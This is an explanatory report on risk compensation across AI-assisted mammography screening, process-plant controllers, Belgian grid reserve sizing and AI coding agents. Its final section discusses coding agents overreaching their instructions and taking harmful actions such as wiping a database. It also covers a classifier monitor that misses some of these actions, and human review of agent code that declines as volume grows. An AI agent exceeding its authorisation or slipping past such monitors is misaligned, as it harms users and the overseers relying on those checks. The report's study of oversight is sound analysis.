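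*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, about 34 of the 262 cancers in the control group would have scored below 10 and gone to a single reader under the AI scheme. If one radiologist misses a quarter of the cancers that two would find, the scheme would miss 8 or 9 of those 34. With two readers for every mammogram, AI would therefore have helped find about 85 extra cancers instead of 76, so the offset fraction is about 0.1.

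On this estimate, the Swedish programme kept nine tenths of the extra detection while saving 48,444 readings. It could do both because the readings it dropped would have found only about one more cancer per 5,700 readings, compared with one per 420 in the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues used the German data to estimate what would happen if no radiologist read the examinations tagged as normal, though no programme in the study worked this way. The workload would fall by 56.7%. The rise in detection would shrink only from 17.6% to 16.7%, an offset of 0.05, and recalls would fall by 15%.

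Programmes can use AI to reduce human readings, find more cancers, or both. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists plus AI also did better than two radiologists alone, though this saves no readings. South Korea's programme already uses only one reader, and detection rose by 13.8% when that reader had AI support.

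### Whether saving work counts as compensation

Dropping the second reading because AI has made screening safer is risk compensation if that reading would have found any additional cancers, even if overall risk still falls. By this definition, MASAI involved risk compensation, but probably not much.

One objection is that the scheme should be compared with the old service, not with the best possible use of AI. Screening with AI found more cancers than two unaided radiologists did, with no clear increase in interval cancers, so women in the AI group were on average no worse off. This is a good reason to approve of the scheme, but the offset is still not zero. A woman whose tumour scores 4 and is overlooked by her only reader might have done better under the old system, where a second radiologist would also have read her mammogram.

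The saved time can also protect other patients. In AJMC's *Change is Coming*, Gommers says it could let radiologists do other clinical work and shorten waiting times. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, estimates that one diagnostic examination, with ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy, takes as much of a radiologist's time as 30 to 50 screening readings. The readings saved in MASAI would therefore free enough time for roughly 1,000 to 1,600 such examinations. If a hospital uses the time this way, it regains elsewhere some of the safety it gave up in screening. If it employs fewer radiologists instead, the benefit is financial. MASAI did not measure how the saved time was used.

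Vejborg heads the screening programme in Denmark's capital region, which stated that its main goal was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. Taken literally, this means an offset of 1, since quality stays at its old level and the whole gain goes to reducing workload. The plan resembles Wilde's thermostat, except that managers chose the setting deliberately and monitor the result. In November 2021 the programme began assigning one reader to examinations with scores up to 5, and less than six months later managers adjusted the setting by raising this limit to 7.

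Openly deciding to use fewer human readings makes it possible to test the change beforehand and reverse it if interval cancers rise, though it doesn't make the change safe. Uber removed the second person from its test cars without a trial comparable to MASAI.

### When the AI is wrong

The estimate of 0.1 assumes that the remaining radiologist reads as well as before. Several experiments have tested whether radiologists do so when the AI's suggestion is wrong.

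In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
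| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These error rates are not rates of missed cancer, because a rating can be in the wrong category without changing what happens to the patient. The inexperienced radiologists also differed most from the others when the suggestion was too high, an error that leads to unnecessary tests.

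In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, using real AI software. The readers judged 60 cases unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. An eye tracker showed that they fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often when using the AI.

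The results for healthy women are harder to explain as automation bias. Where the software had wrongly marked something, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases with AI and 21% without. If they had followed the software, they would have recalled more women. Perhaps they took a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal case with three marks, scored at 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it unaided, but two did so after seeing those scores. Readers may also have become more willing to call any image normal in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

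In an Italian study, radiologists followed deliberately altered AI advice in about a third of cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that showing them a map of what had influenced the AI reduced the rate from 41.7% to 20.0% among junior readers. Senior readers still made errors in about one case in six with the map.

### The images left to one reader

Under a scheme like MASAI's, a cancer with a low score has the least protection against being missed. Only one radiologist reads the image, and that radiologist knows the software rated it low-risk.

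The British results allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If two unaided readers each catch 71% of these cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 92%. One reader with AI caught 39%. If the same proportions applied to MASAI's low-scoring cancers, the scheme would lose about 20 of the 34 instead of 8 or 9. The offset fraction would rise from 0.1 to 0.2, which would still leave most of the extra detection. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult tumours, so a second reader adds less than the calculation assumes.

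That conclusion concerns cancers that radiologists would normally find at screening. Interval cancers are a bigger concern, because in the Norwegian data 55% of them had scored below the top score of 10 at the previous screening. A newer version of the software increased the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but it did not increase the share of interval cancers, so most of those would still have only one reader after an update.

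Radiologists may also miss more cancers in the low-risk pile because cancer is rare there. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes that people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. In the Danish programme's first 13 months with AI, radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-risk examinations. At that rate, someone reading 5,000 of these examinations a year would find one or two cancers.

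MASAI's designers deliberately accepted this shift. Hernström and colleagues call it a "beneficial bias", because knowing that an image is low-risk should reduce false alarms and knowing that it is high-risk should make radiologists look harder. The trial's results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because of this bias, which is the best reason not to apply the laboratory figures directly to screening. Radiologists also used their own judgment. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, and they recalled only 39% of them.

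A programme could check its single readers by occasionally mixing in, among the low-risk cases, old mammograms in which the software had missed a cancer. It could then measure how often one radiologist catches these cancers and how that rate changes over the years.

### From trials to routine service

Radiologists in a trial may be more careful than those in routine service. MASAI had only 16 readers. Most were very experienced, two co-wrote the paper, and all knew which examinations used AI. They also knew researchers would count the cancers they missed. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch says feeling accountable for a decision can reduce automation bias. In routine work that feeling may fade, especially after the AI has correctly given low scores to thousands of examinations.

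Radiologists' growing trust in AI can also improve detection. In MASAI, detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women but 29% higher in the whole trial, which Hernström and colleagues think may reflect radiologists' growing confidence in the software. The gain among the remaining 26,000 women must have been about 60% to raise the total that much, so chance probably contributed too. A radiologist who trusts the AI more will dismiss fewer of its correct warnings, but may also look less carefully at an image with a low score.

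In PRAIM, which studied routine screening, radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. The tag may not explain the difference, since normal images are quicker to read anyway and there were no timings without AI for comparison. The cancer counts are more informative. Among examinations that the software classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, the AI group would have had 36. The shortfall of 16 could be the result of reading tagged images less carefully, but it could also be chance, given the small numbers, or reflect which radiologists chose to use the viewer. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, it would equal only 8% of the 204 cancers found after safety-net alerts,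 so the software would still have helped overall.

The longest published follow-up of a programme that has cut readings comes from Denmark. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared about 60,000 women screened in the year before AI was introduced with 58,000 screened in the first 11 months of its use. Readings fell by 33.5%, cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

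Both improvements may have causes other than AI. The women screened with AI had gone a median of 993 days since their last screening, compared with 845 days for the earlier group. Tumours therefore had 18% longer to grow, which matches the 18% rise in detection. Vejborg's breakdown by length of interval suggests that the longer wait doesn't explain the whole rise. Among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, the detection rate was 0.64% before AI and 0.96% with it. But most of the women screened with AI had waited longer than that, and for them the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The recall rate was unusually high in the year before AI. In the screening round before that, it was 2.5%, so the fall in recalls may have been a return to normal.

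Software can also behave differently at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's system at 12 British sites, where the images differed enough from earlier ones that the thresholds needed resetting. In a scheme like the Danish one, a slightly wrong threshold would send the wrong women to a single reader, and the error might not show up in the detection rate alone.

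Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, would help show whether screening is missing more cancers, though only after a couple of years. In February 2026, more than four years after the Danish programme began dropping second readings, Vejborg still listed the programme's interval-cancer figures as the next step.

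## Power grids and process plants run closer to their limits

The Danish screening programme planned to keep quality stable and use AI to save work. Refineries and chemical plants have long done something similar with ordinary controllers, and some power grids now do it with machine learning. In both industries, people choose the level of risk in advance, so they can calculate what would happen if the aid stopped working.

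### Moving the operating point

Many plants earn more the closer they run to a limit, such as the highest safe pressure in a vessel or the most impurity a customer will accept. Pressures and temperatures fluctuate, so operators set a target average, called the setpoint, some distance below the limit. A better controller reduces the fluctuations, so the company can move the setpoint closer to the limit. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) summarises this as "narrow the variance, shift the target". It adds, however, that control specialists improve the controller but someone else is responsible for shifting the target.

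Suppose the limit is 100 and the standard deviation, the typical size of the fluctuations, is 4. A plant that keeps a margin of three standard deviations runs at 88. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the process exceeds the limit about 0.13% of the time. If a new controller halves the standard deviation to 2, a margin of three standard deviations is only 6, so the plant can run at 94 and still exceed the limit about 0.13% of the time.

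If the company had left the setpoint at 88, the limit would have been six standard deviations away and the chance of crossing it about one in a billion. Moving the setpoint to 94 gives up that whole reduction in risk, so the offset fraction is 1. Risk homeostasis predicts the same full offset for drivers, but here the company chooses it by raising the setpoint.

A company can also use only part of the margin. Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control* describes a controller that halves the variation, after which the plant moves its setpoint by one original standard deviation. In this example the setpoint would be 92.

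| Setpoint | Chance of exceeding the limit, controller working | Chance if the controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | about 1 in a billion | 0.13% |
| 92 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 94 | 0.13% | 6.7% |

A setpoint of 92 is two thirds of the way from 88 to 94, and its offset is only 0.02 while the controller works. The last column shows the risk if the controller fails. At 88, the plant returns to its old risk. At 92, the risk is about 17 times the old one, and at 94 it is about 50 times.

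### When the controller is off

If the plant runs at 94 and the controller fails unnoticed for just 2% of the year, the plant spends twice as long above the limit as the designers intended.

Controllers are often off for longer than that. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older article, cites one survey in which advanced controllers were running 86% of the time and a study of ethylene plants in which the figure was 77%. Some plants abandon a controller because it is too much trouble to maintain. If a plant stayed at 94 while its controller was off 14% of the time, it would exceed the limit about 1% of the time, eight times the intended figure.

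Operators who switch off a controller know it is off and can move the setpoint back to 88. A controller that still seems to work but relies on a faulty sensor or an outdated model of the plant is more dangerous, because operators see no reason to move the setpoint.

### Fluctuations that are not normal

All these figures assume a normal distribution. Control Engineering warns that variations in a real plant are never normally distributed, and that control is typically harder close to a limit. Large deviations are often more common than a normal distribution implies, a pattern called heavy tails. With one common heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), the plant would exceed its limit 0.66% of the time with the controller working, five times as often as intended. After a failure at 94, the figure would be 5.1%, slightly less than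 with a normal distribution.

A controller may also reduce everyday fluctuations without helping much against rare large ones. Suppose a pump failure pushes the process up by 10 units whatever the controller does. A process running at 88 would reach 98 and stay within the limit, but one running at 94 would reach 104 and exceed it. If a pump fails only once every few years, these failures hardly affect the standard deviation, so the calculation doesn't reflect this risk.

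### How Belgium sets its reserves

On a power grid, generation has to match consumption at every moment. If it doesn't, the frequency drifts, and in extreme cases parts of the grid black out. Grid operators therefore pay power stations and other suppliers to stand ready to change their output or consumption at short notice. This capacity, called reserve, is the grid's safety margin, and it costs money even when nobody uses it. Upward reserve covers a shortage of power and downward reserve covers a surplus. De Vos, Stevens and colleagues estimate in *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* that the Belgian grid operator, Elia, paid about €70 million for reserves in 2017.

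At that time Elia calculated its upward reserve once a year and kept the same amount on a calm night as on a windy afternoon, although the risks are quite different. If forecasters expect almost no wind, for example, wind farms can't produce much less than forecast.

Elia (2019) planned to calculate the reserve daily from 2020, and Elia (2022) confirms that it was doing so. Before 7 a.m. each day, software takes the next day's forecasts of wind, solar power, demand and temperature. For each quarter-hour, it then searches two years of records for periods with similar conditions. The *k*-means clustering algorithm sorts past periods into 15 groups, and the nearest neighbours algorithm picks the 3,500 most similar ones. The software combines the sizes of the imbalances in those periods with the chance that a power station or the cable to Britain will fail, and chooses enough reserve to cover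 99.0% of the possible imbalances.

The reserve must always be large enough to cover the largest single loss Elia expects, such as a nuclear reactor of about 1,000 MW shutting down. It must also be large enough to have covered 99.0% of the imbalances in the past two years.

Elia later extended the approach to its automatic reserve, the part that responds without an operator's instruction. Elia (2023) planned to replace a fixed 117 MW with a daily figure, starting in October 2024. According to Elia (2024), the new method uses another machine-learning technique, and Elia adjusts the result according to how well it has kept the grid balanced.

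### How much reserve the daily method saves

De Vos and colleagues simulated the daily method for Belgium in 2020, with a target of 99.9%. Several of them worked for Elia or for N-SIDE, the company that developed the software. The table shows their results for upward reserve with *k*-means clustering.

| | Fixed yearly reserve | Daily reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve in high-risk periods | 1,417 MW | 1,457 MW |
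| Reserve in low-risk periods | 1,417 MW | 1,304 MW |
| Time covered in high-risk periods | 99.86% | 99.89% |
| Time covered in low-risk periods | 99.96% | 99.91% |

Average upward reserve fell by 52 MW, or about 4%, and downward reserve fell by a similar amount. The daily method held more reserve than the fixed amount when risk was high, so it was safer in that respect. The nearest-neighbour version also held more in high-risk periods, but its upward coverage in those periods was no better than the fixed reserve's.

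Overall risk rose slightly in the simulation. The fixed reserve covered 99.93% of the time on average and the *k*-means version 99.90%, so the uncovered time rose from roughly six hours a year to nine. Better forecasts would presumably have reduced the uncovered time if Elia had kept the same average reserve and only moved it to the riskier periods. On that basis, the offset fraction is above 1, although the difference is small and the fixed reserve had been exceeding its target.

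Machine learning accounted for only part of the saving. De Vos and colleagues also tested a simpler method that just checked which large power stations and cables would be running the next day. It cut the upward reserve by 30 MW, about half as much as the machine-learning methods did.

The change in Elia's target may matter more than the algorithm. The rules Elia proposed in October 2019 lowered the target from 99.9%, its level in 2018, to 99.0%, the minimum under European law. This raises the time that imbalances may exceed the reserve from about nine hours a year to about 88. Elia's *Balancing Report* (2020) gives an upward reserve requirement of 1,190 MW for 2018 and 1,039 MW for 2019. That fall came before the daily method started, so comparing reserves in 2018 with those of recent years would exaggerate how much machine learning reduced them.

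These figures measure the amount of reserve, not how often it fell short. A shortfall doesn't necessarily cause a blackout, because Elia can still ask suppliers for more power, start slower power stations or order producers to change their output. Under its rules, Elia must report to the regulator within 15 working days of using most of these measures and provide an overview at least once a year. Those reports would be the best evidence of whether shortfalls have become more common.

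Frequency records are less useful, because all of continental Europe shares one frequency. RTE (2025), the French grid operator, counted 19 frequency deviations in 2023, compared with an average of about 4 a year from 2017 to 2022. A count for the whole continent can't show whether Belgium's reserves contributed to the rise.

### Days unlike the past two years

The daily method is least reliable on days that don't resemble its training data. An event that happens once in ten years has only about a 19% chance of occurring in any two-year period. Even for ordinary conditions, the 99th percentile of 3,500 quarter-hours depends on a few dozen of them, which could all come from two or three bad days.

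Elia also removes some unusual periods from the data, including those with large power-station failures or a breakdown in the link between national electricity markets. It considers such events unrepresentative in only two years of records. It accounts for power-station failures in a separate calculation. The market breakdowns do count towards the historical minimum, but a rare event hardly changes a figure that has to cover only 99% of the time.

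Belgium's offshore wind farms are close together, so one storm can shut down many of them at once. Elia also excludes this risk when it sizes its reserve, because forecasters can usually predict the worst storms a few hours ahead and the companies that sell the power should arrange replacements. If they don't, Elia can start slow power stations before the storm arrives. This is sensible, since holding enough reserve all year for a few storms would be expensive, but it depends on another forecast being right.

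Elia also has backups for technical faults. If the main calculation fails, Elia uses a simpler one, and if that fails too, it uses a figure it updates once a month. These backups help when the software visibly breaks down, but not when it runs normally on a bad weather forecast and produces a plausible but wrong number, as a plant controller can with a faulty sensor.

The simulation gives some idea of how much Elia depends on the forecast. The lowest upward reserve from *k*-means was 1,270 MW, so if the forecast were badly wrong at such a time, Elia would have 147 MW less reserve than under the old fixed amount. The lowest downward reserve was 794 MW, which is 457 MW below the fixed amount, mostly because the software predicted that the cable to Britain would be importing and therefore didn't allow for a sudden loss of exports. In a scenario for 2027 without the largest nuclear reactors,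 the upward reserve varied much more and sometimes fell below 1,000 MW, so both the saving and the dependence on the forecast would be greater.

### Evidence from Britain and California

Elia's rules and reports document its method well, but much of the evidence from Britain consists of forecasts and a supplier's claims. *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* describes a £400,000 project that NESO, Britain's grid operator, ran from 2021 to 2024 with the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy. NESO wanted enough reserve to match its "risk appetite" with as little excess as possible. The Smith Institute claims in *National Energy System Operator* that the software could save more than 300 MW in each half-hour once NESO puts it into live use. The supplier's estimate doesn't show that NESO has reduced its reserves by that much.

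NESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* gives a much larger saving of £368 million in balancing and reserve costs. That saving came from a wider programme, so it doesn't measure what machine learning achieved.

The Smith Institute's software shows control-room staff how much risk they are running and why the model recommends a given reserve. They can change the recommendation and see how the risk changes. This makes it harder for anyone to narrow the margin without noticing.

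As batteries become common, grid operators may also have less incentive to narrow the margin and rely on precise forecasts. A study of California by the consultancy E3 found that savings from better reserve requirements approach zero once the state has the 14 gigawatts of batteries it expects by 2030, because batteries can then supply plenty of reserve.

### Power lines and the weather

Grid operators also run power lines closer to their limits without any AI. Current heats a line, making it expand and sag towards the trees or ground below, so operators keep the current within a limit called the line rating. A fixed rating assumes unfavourable weather, such as a hot day with little wind. A weather-dependent rating allows more current when the air is cooler or the wind stronger.

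Suppose a line is allowed to reach 75°C and its fixed rating assumes air at 40°C. Heating rises with the square of the current, and cooling is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the line and the air. Ignoring wind and sunshine, the line could carry about 25% more current than the fixed rating allows when the air is at 20°C. On a rare 45°C day, it should carry about 7% less. Like Elia's daily reserve, the adjustable rating leaves more margin than the fixed one when conditions are worst and less the rest of the time.

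However, line ratings are easier to check than reserve sizes. A sensor on the line can measure its temperature or sag, so an operator can discover within minutes that a rating is too high. Elia finds out that its reserve is too small only when a large enough imbalance occurs.

### Is constant risk a good target?

Supporters of these methods can argue that they are meant to cut costs while keeping risk constant. More reserve always makes the grid a little safer, but customers pay for it, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. A published target approved by a regulator is a better basis for that decision than a margin left over from an older method. Using a target also shows where the old margin was too small, as it was in Belgium when the risk was high. De Vos and colleagues estimated that the machine-learning methods would save €2.5 to 3 million a year, against costs of about €1 million.

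The main objection is that risk stays the same only while the forecast or controller works. In the example, a plant at 88 with the old controller and a plant at 94 with the new one have the same chance of exceeding the limit in an ordinary year, and their records would look alike. The plants differ only when the new controller fails, and managers may not discover the difference for years. On a grid, a forecast error could also affect neighbouring countries at the same time, when Elia was counting on sharing their reserves.

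Ordinary years can show whether the reserve falls short too often. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so with a target of 99.0% the imbalance should exceed the reserve in about 350 of them. If it happened 700 times, Elia would soon know that something was wrong. But the target limits only how often the reserve falls short, so a shortfall of 5 MW counts the same as one of 500 MW. Elia can learn very little from a few ordinary years about how likely the larger one is.

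Both arguments are sound, but the objection is stronger for the plant at 94 than for Elia, whose minimum reserve doesn't depend on the weather forecast. A plant could get similar protection by moving its setpoint back automatically whenever the controller's performance worsens. Its managers should also know the risk with the controller working (0.13%) and without it (6.7%) before they approve a new setpoint.

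Grid operators could test the forecast in a similar way, by running the software on past days when the weather forecast was badly wrong and checking how much reserve it would have chosen. Elia planned to trial the daily method for its automatic reserve from July to September, publishing the results each day while still using the fixed amount. Those dates would have missed the winter storms.

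## Coding agents and automated checks on their work

Unlike grid operators and plant managers, software companies that use AI coding agents usually can't estimate a risk before they accept it, because they don't know how many of an agent's mistakes each check would catch. Some have relaxed the human checks anyway and rely on a second AI system to check the agent's work.

### What agents do and who checks them

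A coding agent is a language model that can operate a computer. A developer might ask it to fix a login error. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and tries again if a test fails. The developer then sends the result to colleagues as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the company's software. Once somebody merges the pull request, the changes become part of the main code, which at many companies soon runs the live service.

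Agents can also do harm before anyone merges their code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the code an agent produces from the actions it takes while producing it, which may leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent could wipe a database while testing a login fix and still submit a correct fix.

Coding agents usually show the developer a permission prompt before they run a command or change a file. A colleague usually reviews the code in a pull request, then approves it or asks for changes. AI monitors can also do both kinds of check, with one looking for bugs in pull requests and another judging each action and blocking dangerous ones.

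Developers can relax by approving prompts without reading them or by giving the agent access to more systems, which narrows the safety margin. They can also merge more changes, which increases exposure. Running several agents at once narrows the margin and increases exposure. All four of Hedlund's conditions for compensation are present, since developers notice the checks all day, have less to do because of them, save time by relying on them, and can often turn off the prompts with one setting.

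### From approving each step to watching for trouble

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

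Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. The two trends are consistent because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has switched the prompts off can only watch and step in. Anthropic therefore interprets the figures as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble, not as users giving up oversight.

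That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch as much as they did before. The Decoder points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and refusing a prompt is also an intervention. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of prompts, so they refuse 7%. If a turn had just two prompts and refusals were spread at random, about 14% of turns would include a refusal, more than the 9% that experienced users interrupt. Refusals probably cluster in a few turns, so the true share of turns with a refusal may be lower.

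Many interruptions are also unrelated to danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, while warier people may have given up. Anthropic adds that some users may simply be changing a default they never liked.

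People also oversaw less of the agents' work on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer. Only 0.8% of all actions seemed irreversible, but Claude made these classifications and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data.

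### What an approval rate can show

An acceptance rate of 93% is compatible with careful review, because most of what an agent does is harmless. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive developer would accept 99.9% of prompts. To measure attention, researchers need to know what share of dangerous actions developers refuse. They could find out with a simulated agent that sometimes exceeds its instructions, like the one in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

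There are still good reasons to think attention fades. Anthropic says users who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some prompts are also hard to judge even when read carefully, because they show a command but not what it will do to the user's files.

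Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which an AI classifier takes over most approvals. It lets routine actions through and blocks those that seem dangerous and that the user did not authorise. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier misses actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

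Whether auto mode reduces risk depends on how carefully the developer read the prompts before using it. The direct effect is the improvement if the developer kept reading them and the classifier also checked every action. The table is based on the assumptions that the classifier has a 17% miss rate and that its mistakes are unrelated to the developer's.

| Dangerous actions the developer missed before | Missed if the developer keeps reading | Missed by the classifier alone | Offset fraction |
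|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 17% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 8.5% | 17% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 17% | 17% | 0 |

Auto mode increases the risk for a developer who reviewed actions carefully, but removes most of it for one who approved everything, because that developer had no careful review to give up. Anthropic recommends it mainly for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and says it is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. Its net effect therefore depends on which kind of developer turns it on, and Anthropic gives no figures on that.

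### Twice as many changes and fewer human reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of what happens to code review when developers use AI, though it covers only one software company. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

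| | At first | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its early-2025 level. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because the developers chose when to start using it. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46% rise to AI.

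Total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing code, so the percentages understate the fall in human review. If the first column is right for early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time had no human review. By April 2026 the company was handling 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many as before.

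The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers did not seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. After He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size, pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Human review probably declined because there was too much to read, not because people thought AI code needed less checking.

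Towards the end of the study, the company also deliberately began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. This resembles a breast screening programme dropping its second reader, except that nobody had first run a trial to see what the missing reviews would have caught.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same as before coding agents arrived. The typical review rate for those with traceable AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

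The same analysis found a much lower rate, below 30%, for "fleet operators", who seem to run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before they had such agents, so about 30 points of the 50-point gap between them and everyone else already existed then.

Heavy workloads may not be the only reason for light review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

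### What a flat revert rate means

Developers can revert a change that causes trouble by merging another change that undoes it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as volume grew. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly flat, falling from 91% to 85%.

Even if the revert rate stays the same, twice as many changes would mean twice as many reverts, and customers might face twice as many faults.

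By the model's estimate, reverts per developer at this company rose by 40%, while all pull requests per developer rose by 80%. The risk that any given change would be reverted therefore fell by about 22%. If reverts grew more slowly than pull requests to the same extent across the whole company, its total number of reverts rose by a factor of about 2.4. These figures are rough, and under stricter controls for the calendar month, starting to use AI had no clear effect on the number of reverts.

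Reverts are also an incomplete measure of harm. People revert a change only after noticing a fault, and they may notice fewer faults when there are fewer human reviewers. Agents also make it easy to repair a bad change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones.

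Researchers checked whether developers were fixing their own AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after these merges, developers were busier than after other changes, but they were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. The test could not link a fix to the change that caused the problem, and it missed fixes by other people. The evidence makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely but can't rule out a slower decline.

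Calculating an offset fraction would require knowing how many faults the AI reviewer would catch if people reviewed as much as before, and how many faults reached customers. The company's target measured only merged pull requests.

### Secure code and confidence

Code review matters most when the author doesn't know that something is wrong, and an early experiment suggested that AI might make this more common. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three of the participants had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and 14 did not.

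People with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks analysed. On a database task, 36% of them left their code open to SQL injection, a common attack, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. Assistant users also rated their answers as more secure on average. Among them, those with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure answers.

The result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Across all tasks combined, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance after Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and training. The control group was also so small that each person made up 7% of it.

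Newer experiments have not found that assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues assigned 159 developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Among those who produced working software, average security scores were 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 19% of developers with AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without it, but about 95% of both groups left the software open to another common attack. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

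In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them produce working code but did not significantly improve its security. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not realise their finished code was insecure. Leaving security out of a prompt can matter, because *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that assistants tend to omit security measures unless someone requests them.

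These experiments are therefore poor evidence of risk compensation. If an assistant makes code work better but no more secure, there is no direct security benefit for developers to offset by taking less care. A developer who feels safer and checks less would add risk. The experiments also used older assistants that mostly suggested code, so their results may not apply to current agents.

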